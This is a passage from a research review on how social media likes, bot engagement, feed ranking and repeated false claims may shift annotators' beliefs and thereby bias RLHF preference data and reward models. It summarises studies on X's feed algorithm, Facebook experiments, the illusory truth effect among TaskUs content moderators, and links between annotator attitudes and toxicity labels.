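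A search found no studies that measured experts' private opinions before and after they gained an audience, so the claim that audiences change what experts believe is untested. Hasan and colleagues provide moderate evidence that attention influences what experts post, but that is only the first step in the argument.

### Fake votes on a news site

Approval can also come from bots, which are accounts run by software. If bots like an expert's posts, the expert might learn to write more of the same. Bot likes on other people's posts might also persuade onlookers that an opinion is popular. Researchers have tested this second effect more directly, usually by adding the fake approval themselves.

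Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. MIT News reports that they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers cannot name the site for legal reasons, but Aral compares it to Reddit. Random assignment was essential because a comment with many upvotes might just be a good comment.

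A fake positive rating made later positive ratings 32% more likely. If 10% of readers would otherwise have upvoted a comment, about 13% would do so after the manipulation. These extra votes led to more upvotes, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. Fake negative ratings had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Bots on a site like this may therefore be more effective at promoting an opinion than at suppressing one.

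This is strong evidence that fake approval changes how people vote, but it's less clear whether it changes what they think. In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Aral suggests that seeing other people's appreciation can make us share their positive feelings. But readers might also upvote a comment just to join in.

Voting on a comment is closer to an annotator's task than most of the behaviour in these studies, but an annotator comparing two AI answers normally sees no vote count. This kind of herding should therefore not occur unless the interface shows other people's choices. Bots can also vote directly on public AI leaderboards, without having to change anyone's opinion.

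### Like counts that most people miss

A pair of online experiments from July 2020 came closer to measuring belief. The researchers showed people in Ireland, Italy and the United States six real messages about COVID-19 policy, made to look like tweets from strangers. Three put public health first and three put the economy first. They randomly varied which side looked popular by giving its tweets 50–100 likes and the others at most ten. Participants then gave their own policy views in an anonymous survey, so they had no audience to please.

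The like counts made no difference across the 1,384 people in the main analysis, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely. Among the 359 who used Facebook or Twitter for more than an hour a day, opinions moved by about 0.12 standard deviations towards the side that looked popular. The effect was concentrated among the 139 of them who could later say which side had received more likes, whose opinions moved by about 0.38 standard deviations. Only about a third of all participants correctly identified that side.

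The researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the fake likes, so the results don't establish that fake likes influence people who notice them. People may notice likes more readily when the likes support what they already think. There were signs of this among lighter users, though the result for heavy users remained when the researchers adjusted for earlier opinions and other characteristics.

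Another part of the experiment is harder to reconcile with that conclusion. The researchers first showed an additional group of Americans an unrelated tweet and asked how many likes it had, to make them pay attention to the numbers. The effect on social media users disappeared in this group, though it should have grown stronger if noticing likes is what matters. Perhaps people discount like counts once they think about them, or perhaps the original effect was partly chance.

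A rough calculation shows how such shifts could affect a reward model. Suppose annotators' opinions on some question follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, so that half prefer each kind of answer. If everyone moved by 0.12 standard deviations in the same direction, about 55% would prefer one kind, and the reward model would learn a bonus of about 0.19 for it under the Bradley–Terry model. If only a tenth of annotators moved, by 0.38 standard deviations, the bonus would be about 0.06. If there were no effect, as in the overall result, the bonus would be zero. The most realistic figure depends partly on how many annotators are heavy social media users. The calculation also assumes that the shift lasts and carries over to judgements of AI answers. That is uncertain, because participants gave their opinions minutes after seeing the tweets, on a new issue that many people had not yet made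 up their minds about.

### Fake likes on one's own posts

Less is known about bots that reward the author of a post. The laboratory studies in Leipzig and Amsterdam used invented feedback on people's own opinions and found little sign that approval changed those opinions. Muchnik and colleagues gave fake votes to real commenters, but mainly reported how other readers responded, not what the commenters wrote next. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak used a large field experiment on Twitter to study how receiving engagement affects users' later behaviour, rather than their private beliefs. A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that gave people's own posts fake likes on a real platform and later measured their private opinions.

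In principle, a fake like should work on an author as well as a real one if the author believes it is real. But authors are better placed than onlookers to spot fakes. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *When "Likers" Go Private* that since June 2024, X users have been able to see who liked their own posts but not who liked other people's. An expert who suddenly becomes popular could look through the list for suspicious accounts. Onlookers can no longer do this, so the change may have made it easier to mislead them with fake likes.

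It is hard to tell how much approval bots supply. Garg and Fetzer classed about 5% of the accounts in their random US sample as more likely than not to be bots. Hasan and colleagues used a different detector with nearly the same threshold and flagged 9.7% of their accounts, even though most of the accounts on their starting list belonged to scientists or other researchers. Bots are unlikely to be twice as common among scientists as among the general public, so the difference probably comes more from the detectors and how the researchers chose the accounts. Both datasets also end by 2022, so they don't include accounts run by today's language models, which can write much more like people.

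One automated account can like thousands of posts, so even an accurate count of bots would not show how many likes they give. Chuai and colleagues suggest that a small number of very active or automated accounts may generate much of the engagement on X. This could help explain why hiding likers' names made no detectable difference to likes on risky posts, but the researchers did not measure how many of those likes came from bots.

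## The experiment on X's feed algorithm

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a ranked feed changes its readers' opinions. It reports an experiment that the researchers ran without X's cooperation.

X lets its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which is the default, reorders these posts, hides some and adds posts from other accounts. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and then answer a survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one. The researchers analysed these two groups separately, so they could measure the effect of turning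 the algorithm on for people who had kept it off and of turning it off for people who were used to it.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

| Answer in the final survey | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Switched off | Algorithmic throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
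| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| People in the group | 626 | 580 | 1,841 | 1,918 |

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Before rounding, the differences between the first two groups were 4.7 percentage points on policy priorities, 5.5 on the Trump investigations and 7.4 on Zelensky. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

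Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate for the combined index was 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction if anything, and its P value of 0.453 implies an interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. This estimate is the more precise of the two because this part of the experiment had three times as many people. A full reversal would have been −0.12, nearly three standard errors from the actual estimate, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

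Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. However, Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and the share from political activists rose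 from 21.5% to 27.3%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one, and the shift from news organisations to activists was larger than the change in either side's share. The experiment cannot show which of these changes affected people's opinions.

The experiment also can't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the shift may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement at a time when conservative posts happened to be engaging. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the platform owner's preferences as a possible cause. If Quattrociocchi is right, the same kind of ranking could push opinion to the left in another country or year.

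### Accounts that stay after the algorithm goes

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't know, and they start following some of them. If they later switch the algorithm off and return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

The follow data weakly support this. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, the figure for following conservative accounts was 11.7% for those switched to the algorithm for seven weeks and 8.0% for those who were not, a difference with an interval from 0.5 to 7.0 points. These figures are probably the average share of conservative accounts among those each person followed. The paper describes them as the chance of following any conservative account, but elsewhere it labels the measure a share, and the interval is too narrow for a yes-or-no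 measure in groups this small.

The groups were small because the researchers could only examine people who agreed to share their usernames. These were 270 of the 580 people who switched and 286 of the 626 who did not. The researchers also tested ten measures of whom people followed. The clearest result, a rise in following conservative activist accounts, had a P value of 0.010, which would not be significant after the strictest correction for ten tests.

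The browser extension provides a more direct test because it recorded both feeds, whichever one a person was using. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the chronological feeds of those who had not (interval 2.6 to 15.5). A chronological feed contains only what followed accounts post, so these feeds were roughly what people who had switched would have seen if they had turned the algorithm off that day. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment. But only 599 people, spread over all four groups, were running the extension at the end.

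Imperfect compliance is unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Of the people who ran the extension, 89.15% were on their assigned feed, and 85.38% of all participants said they had kept to theirs always or most of the time. Both figures may be a little high, since the extension recorded only the moment when people ran it, and people who are paid to follow an instruction may overstate how well they did. But even if only 85% complied in every group and the rest used the other feed throughout, the share using the algorithm would still differ by about 70 percentage points between the groups. That would shrink any effect by less than a third, which is far too little to hide a reversal of 0.12.

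A bigger weakness is that nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The claim that its effects persist rests on comparing new users of the algorithmic feed with established ones, but the new users, who began on the chronological feed, were slightly older and more educated and had previously chosen to leave the default. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. They also asked about policy and current events only once, at the end, so they could not trace how any one person's opinions changed or how long a change lasted.

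Two other experiments tested whether following an account changes what people think. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. The strongest encouragement was a $20 quiz every two weeks about the creators' videos. Around the election, people with this incentive held policy positions about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people paid to follow non-political creators, partly because the second group had become more conservative. By January the differences in attitudes had faded, but people who had followed the progressive creators still favoured liberal causes more when they chose where to donate.

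*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports on the opposite treatment. Paying X users to unfollow such influencers improved their feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. Both results make the explanation for the asymmetry more plausible, because they suggest that people's opinions depend on whom they follow and not only on how a platform ranks posts.

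### Why the Facebook experiments found no change

The earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram seem at first to contradict this. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, their feelings about the parties and their positions on issues did not change significantly.

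Princeton SPIA (2023) describes a related experiment that removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users. They saw much less political news, but their attitudes stayed the same. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

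All three Meta experiments took something away from people already used to the algorithm. They therefore correspond to the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off, which also found no effect. An experiment would contradict Gauthier and colleagues if it switched an algorithm on and opinions didn't change, but none of the Meta experiments switched one on.

But Facebook's algorithm may have had little effect on political opinion in the first place, which would explain the Facebook results more simply. An experiment that only removes an algorithm cannot distinguish an effect that persists from one that never existed. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, whereas about half the posts that the browser extension recorded on X were political.

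Experiments like these also leave the rest of the platform unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may influence attitudes indirectly, by changing what people choose to write. A user who moves to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what gets likes. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change the feed for everyone.

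### Re-ranking hostile posts

A third kind of experiment keeps the algorithmic feed but changes which posts appear near the top. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one run on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down the feeds of some participants and added more of them to the feeds of others.

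The next day, the researchers asked everyone how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper's 2024 version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports that people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects run in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. The researchers did not test whether the effects lasted.

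Removing something from a feed can therefore change people's feelings, including the ones that did not change in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. The results probably differ because the experiments removed different things. Switching to the chronological feed leaves in place the hostile posts from accounts a user follows. Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down regardless of who wrote them, and participants saw 91% fewer than the control group. They also asked about feelings within a day, when a temporary effect would still show.

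On this reading, the three sets of results are compatible. Switching the algorithm on gives people new accounts to follow, and some of their opinions shift. Switching it off leaves those accounts in place, so little changes on either X or Facebook. Re-ranking acts on the posts directly, so it can affect even established users. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources is harder to explain this way, because it reduced posts from sources people already saw and still found no effect. Perhaps reducing them by a third was not enough, or perhaps hostility matters more than whether a source shares the reader's politics.

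A longer experiment suggests that re-ranking has small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in users' warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, so changing everything people see might have a larger effect.

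### Annotators who already use the feed

The participants in these experiments were ordinary social media users who answered questions about politics and did no labelling. The experiments therefore don't show how much of such a shift would carry over to judgements of AI answers. But if a feed's effects persist, some obvious precautions against them would fail.

One such precaution is for annotators to take a break from the feed before they start labelling. Seven weeks on the chronological feed had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who were used to the algorithm, so a week or two probably wouldn't either. Leaving the platform altogether might help, as Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. Unfollowing particular accounts may also work, but an employer that told annotators whom to unfollow would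 be exerting political influence.

If a developer asked half its annotators to turn off their algorithmic feeds for two months and found no difference between the two halves' labels, feeds might still affect labels, because they might have changed both halves years earlier. A better experiment would start with people who don't yet use an algorithmic feed and switch it on for a random half. Such people may be hard to find, since three-quarters of the X users in the 2023 experiment were already using the algorithmic feed. Switching it on might also bias the people in the experiment.

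Balancing a pool of annotators by party would not reveal a shift like the one in the X experiment, where people's opinions on current issues changed but their party identification did not. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would still look balanced afterwards. But if, as the results suggest, Republicans and independents moved to the right and Democrats hardly moved, the pool's average opinion would move to the right. The feed algorithm is therefore a possible source of correlated shift among annotators.

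Feeds can also change what people believe about others. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, who also led the study of likes and outrage on Twitter. His team randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform similar to X, to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed ranked by engagement contained more outraged and political content than a chronological one, by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. An annotator who made the same mistake might be too lenient when asked whether most people would find an answer offensive, even if their own standards had not changed. The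 feed had no significant effect on what participants themselves posted, liked or shared, so a developer who checked annotators' public activity for its influence would probably miss it.

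## Content moderators and belief in repeated false claims

A ranked feed also determines which claims people see repeatedly, and repetition can influence belief even without likes or an audience. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a claim more accurate after having seen it before. The usual explanation is that a familiar claim is easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*). Researchers have tested the effect on content moderators, who check social media posts against written rules. Their work is closer to an annotator's than that of anyone else in these studies.

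### Conspiracy theories at a moderation site

Much of the concern about moderators' beliefs comes from *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), an article in The Verge based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. One former employee had watched so many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack that he came to believe them. Another had begun to question whether parts of the Holocaust happened. Moderators were at first horrified by the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, but as conspiracy posts accumulated, some began to doubt that the students had really been there.

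Such testimony is good evidence that this can happen to moderators. It can't show how often it happens, because about 1,000 people moderated content at the site and those who agreed to talk may have been unusual. A Facebook spokeswoman said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. The testimony also can't show that repetition was the cause. The videos made arguments, one auditor was trying to persuade colleagues that the Earth is flat, and some workers looked up the theories online. The man who changed his mind about 9/11 also had post-traumatic stress disorder. Nobody had recorded what the moderators believed before they started the job.

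Newton also describes a more direct way for engagement to affect moderators' decisions. Managers posted instructions on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook with a feed ranked by engagement. After a mass shooting, for example, they might tell moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of the feed. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is an example of engagement ranking changing moderators' paid judgements without changing their beliefs about the world.

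Cognizant's quality checks might not have caught a false belief that moderators and auditors shared. The company's target was 95% "accuracy", meaning how often auditors agreed with moderators' decisions. If both groups came to believe the same false claim, they could go on agreeing.

### A company that sells both moderation and AI feedback

The controlled experiments took place at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also supplies AI training data. TaskUs' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists data annotation and "structured human feedback processes" for improving language models among its services. AI services brought in about $213 million that year, or 18% of the company's $1.18 billion in revenue. In 2024, they brought in 14% of $995 million. Trust and safety work, which includes content moderation, brought in 26% of revenue in 2025.

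TaskUs' AI work includes the kind of judgement that RLHF depends on. Its *Data Feedback & Evaluations* page lists ranking a model's outputs among its reviewers' tasks, and its *Smarter Data Review for Safer LLMs* describes how the company redesigned a European AI firm's RLHF review process. Its content moderators and AI reviewers may overlap, since TaskUs reports that "specialized moderators" help evaluate and fine-tune language models. But the moderators in the experiments judged news headlines, and nothing indicates that they also worked on AI.

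### Sixteen headlines, then forty-eight

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) describe three sets of experiments in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. Four of the eight researchers worked for TaskUs and one for Google, but the team registered its hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which left less room to choose a convenient result.

The first experiment involved 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who had worked at TaskUs for at least three months and took part during their shifts. The researchers collected 48 headlines about COVID-19. Half were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and the other half were false and came from fact-checking sites.

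Each moderator first rated how interesting they found 16 of the headlines, chosen at random from both halves. They then answered questionnaires about themselves, partly as a distraction, and finally rated the accuracy of all 48 headlines on a six-point scale. The 16 repeated headlines differed from one moderator to the next, so higher accuracy ratings for repeated headlines would not simply mean that those headlines were more believable to begin with.

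The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, a difference of 3.2 percentage points and a relative increase of 7.1%. Repetition raised ratings by 0.10 points on the six-point scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). According to the abstract, exposure to false claims increased belief by 7.1%, but this figure covers true and false headlines together.

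Repetition raised the moderators' belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. They could still tell the two apart, and rated the true ones 0.66 points higher on average. The increase in belief would be easy to miss in a quality check with equal numbers of true and false items, because extra correct answers on the true items would offset extra mistakes on the false ones. Real moderation queues or feeds may contain a very different mix.

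Lin and colleagues had thought that moderators' work might protect them by giving them a habit of checking accuracy. The result counts against strong protection, but the experiment did not test ordinary moderation. The researchers told participants to think about how interesting the claims were, which could have displaced a habit they normally have. But moderation often involves applying a policy rather than deciding what is true, so the habit may be weaker than expected.

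### Asking about accuracy first

Lin and colleagues next tested a simple remedy, first with members of the public in India and the Philippines and then with a second group of TaskUs moderators. When participants first saw the 16 headlines, half rated how interesting the headlines were, as before, and the other half rated how accurate they were. The table shows the results for false headlines in points on the six-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

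| Participants | People | Effect of repetition after rating interest | Change in that effect when people rated accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public in India | 997 | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) |
| Public in the Philippines | 1,184 | +0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.11) |
| TaskUs moderators | 239 | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.18) | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |

In all three samples, rating accuracy first removed the effect of repetition on belief in false headlines. In the Philippines, people who rated accuracy first found repeated false headlines slightly less believable than new ones.

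The evidence is weaker for moderators than for the public. Both of the moderators' intervals come close to zero, and 50 of the 289 moderators who started the experiment dropped out. The survey software did not record which version those 50 received. Among moderators who rated interest first, the effect of repetition on true and false headlines combined was 0.06 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.12, so this experiment only weakly replicates the first one.

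People who rated accuracy twice might also have repeated their first answer from memory. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, made this harder by using different scales for the two ratings. In their first experiment, with 172 Americans, repetition increased belief among people who had first rated interest but not among those who had first rated truthfulness. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), but the same pattern appeared in a larger second experiment.

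Calvillo and Smelter describe earlier experiments in which judging truth first prevented the effect only when people knew enough to recognise false statements. Being careful might therefore do little to protect an annotator reading claims about an unfamiliar branch of medicine.

### Why choosing the better answer may not protect annotators

Choosing the more interesting or pleasing of two answers is similar to rating interest in these experiments, the condition in which people remained susceptible to the effect. Annotators may read hundreds of AI answers, some containing the same false claim. If they judge the answers mainly on tone or helpfulness, they could become familiar with the claim without considering whether it is true. Participants in these experiments did not compare AI answers, so applying the results to annotators is an inference. Annotators who check facts before choosing may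 be less susceptible.

Tasks other than rating interest can also leave people susceptible to the effect. Calvillo and Smelter compare two earlier studies of news headlines and find that repetition had a larger effect when people had first rated how funny the headlines were than when they had rated how willing they were to share them. They suggest that people consider some of the same things when deciding whether to share a headline as when deciding whether it is true, but not when judging how funny it is. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

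Claims that annotators have already seen on social media are a harder problem. In every experiment here, the illusory truth effect appeared even while participants were rating accuracy. Considering accuracy the first time they saw a claim protected them. Annotators first see a claim from a feed before they start work, so asking them to rate its accuracy at work may be too late to undo the effect.

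### The size of the effect and the failure of warnings

The headline experiments are part of a large literature on repetition and belief. Ye and colleagues combined 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the published record. After correcting for this, they estimated the average effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). For news headlines it was only 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34), perhaps because the format makes people more cautious or because many headlines are easier to judge than the ambiguous trivia in other studies. Almost all the studies took place in Europe or North America, so the results from India and the Philippines are a useful addition.

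The first task also mattered in the wider literature. The average effect was 0.10 when people judged truth at first exposure, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task such as rating interest, and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Scrolling through a feed is probably closer to the last two.

Warnings did not reliably help. The effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before the first exposure that some statements might be false and 0.44 in studies that did not, but this difference was not significant after adjusting for other features of the studies. Warnings just before the final ratings made almost no difference (0.38 against 0.37). Many papers did not clearly report whether participants were warned, and at least one experiment found that an early warning worked, so these results do not prove that all warnings are useless. But a general reminder that the internet contains many false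 claims is unlikely to be enough.

Knowing that a source is untrustworthy does not seem to stop repetition from making its claims more believable. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 people read statements about invented brands, some labelled as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. They later rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether 20% or 60% of what they had read was advertising. They did not rate repeated advertising claims significantly lower than the other repeated claims. In a second experiment, people judged whether statements were true when they first saw them, and the effect disappeared.

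Information about a particular claim works better than a general warning. In studies that flagged specific statements as false at first exposure, Ye and colleagues found that people later rated those statements as less true than new ones. Correcting people's answers appeared to work especially well, while simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, though there were few estimates for either.

Ye and colleagues note that the benefit of judging truth first seems to disappear after about two days, whereas studies that waited more than a week still found an average repetition effect of 0.25. Lin and colleagues tested their remedy only within one short session, so they could not tell whether it would protect a moderator until the following week.

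### From repeated headlines to feeds and AI answers

These experiments mainly concern the second link in the chain, from what people see to what they believe. They are only indirectly relevant to engagement signals, because participants received no likes or other approval for believing anything and the researchers chose what to repeat. On social media, an engagement ranking determines what is repeated, and may show a popular claim many times. Earlier research cited by Lin and colleagues found that the effect grows with further exposures, but their own participants saw each headline only once before rating its accuracy.

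An AI answer would rarely repeat a post word for word, but a paraphrase might also increase belief in a false claim. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of exact repetition and paraphrase. The estimated effect was larger for paraphrase (0.63 against 0.36), but that estimate is based on only 16 results.

A rough calculation suggests how much a single earlier exposure to a claim could matter. Suppose two AI answers each make one factual claim, and the claims would seem equally plausible if annotators had not seen the first one before. Annotators prefer the answer they think is true, and choose at random if they think both are true or both are false. If they believe the familiar claim 48.5% of the time and the new one 45.3% of the time, the familiar answer wins 51.6% of comparisons. A reward model would then learn to give the familiar answer a bonus of about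 0.06, less than half the 0.15 in the earlier worked example. The bonus would be smaller if only some annotators had seen the claim, or if they also cared about style.

The experiments may also do little to explain the beliefs that moderators in Phoenix described. COVID-19 headlines were often hard to judge at the time, and rating one as slightly more accurate is a much smaller change in belief than deciding that 9/11 was not a terrorist attack. Some researchers have found that repetition makes very implausible claims more believable, while others have found no reliable effect on the most extreme ones.

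Lin and colleagues warn that if repeated exposure makes moderators worse at recognising false claims, their decisions could become poorer training data for the software that flags posts. They did not train any software to test this. Their experiment chose headlines at random, so the effect fell on different claims for different moderators. A platform that shows everyone the same popular claims could instead shift many moderators' judgements of those claims together.

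## How annotators' beliefs enter preference data and reward models

A change in an annotator's beliefs can affect a model only if it changes the labels they give. The best evidence on the link between beliefs and labels comes from research on toxic language, where people labelled posts to train automatic filters well before human feedback was used to train chatbots.

### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

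Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowd workers how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The researchers did not define toxicity because they wanted people's own perceptions. The workers then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditionalism and empathy. The table shows how these answers correlated with ratings of the prejudiced posts.

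| Annotator's belief or attitude | Correlation with rating posts as offensive | Correlation with rating posts as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | +0.38 | +0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
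| Belief in one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

These links are strong for a subjective task. Differences in racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in offensiveness ratings, and differences in politics for about 14%. Conservatives found swearing slightly more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17), so they were not more lenient about everything. For posts in African American English, the correlations were below 0.1.

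A second study was closer to ordinary annotation, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six people rating each post. It found much weaker links between beliefs and ratings. The coefficient for racist beliefs was −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism, and politics had no significant association with ratings of the prejudiced posts. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, but somewhat weaker links are to be expected because the second study measured each attitude with one question and analysed individual ratings. The first reduced noise by averaging each person's ratings over five posts. A single label in a real dataset is therefore probably harder to predict from beliefs than the table suggests.

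Neither study changed anyone's beliefs. Upbringing, friends or experience of racism could influence both a person's politics and their reaction to a post, so the correlations don't show how much a person's labels would change if a feed changed their beliefs. In the first study, people also reported their attitudes after rating the posts, and some may have answered to seem consistent with their ratings.

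### Ratings of AI answers

Similar differences appear when people judge chatbots. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers 27% higher than liberals on emotional awareness and 27.9% higher on sensitivity. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. Ratings of toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping showed no significant political difference.

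Politics also left most of the variation unexplained. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

General leniency may not matter in preference data. An annotator who scores every answer one point higher still picks the same winner in each comparison. A belief affects the result only if it changes one answer's score more than the other's, for example because only one contains a remark the annotator finds offensive.

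### What a model learns from one group's labels

Sap and colleagues tested whether Perspective API, a commercial system that scores text for toxicity, reflected annotators' beliefs. On prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and a closer match with one group's ratings doesn't show whose labels the system learned from.

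Ali and colleagues ran a more direct test by training models on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a chatbot to favour preferred answers without building a separate reward model. Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings, and the researchers repeated the training starting from seven different base models. They then used an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

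Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. White annotators' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black annotators' ratings, and women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's. Training on emotional-awareness ratings raised scores by 0.083 over the untrained models, so the political gap was more than half as large as that gain. The gender gap was only about a seventh of the reduction in toxicity from training on toxicity ratings.

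Because each comparison used the same base models, these differences must come from the training data. They may not come entirely from the annotators' beliefs, since each person rated only five answers and the groups probably rated somewhat different sets. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher on it. Perhaps the more generous ratings separated good answers from bad ones less clearly, or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Higher average ratings from a group of annotators therefore don't necessarily lead to a model that scores higher.

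How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than the annotators' gender. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking a majority vote on each answer reduced it by 0.158.

### What comes from the base model

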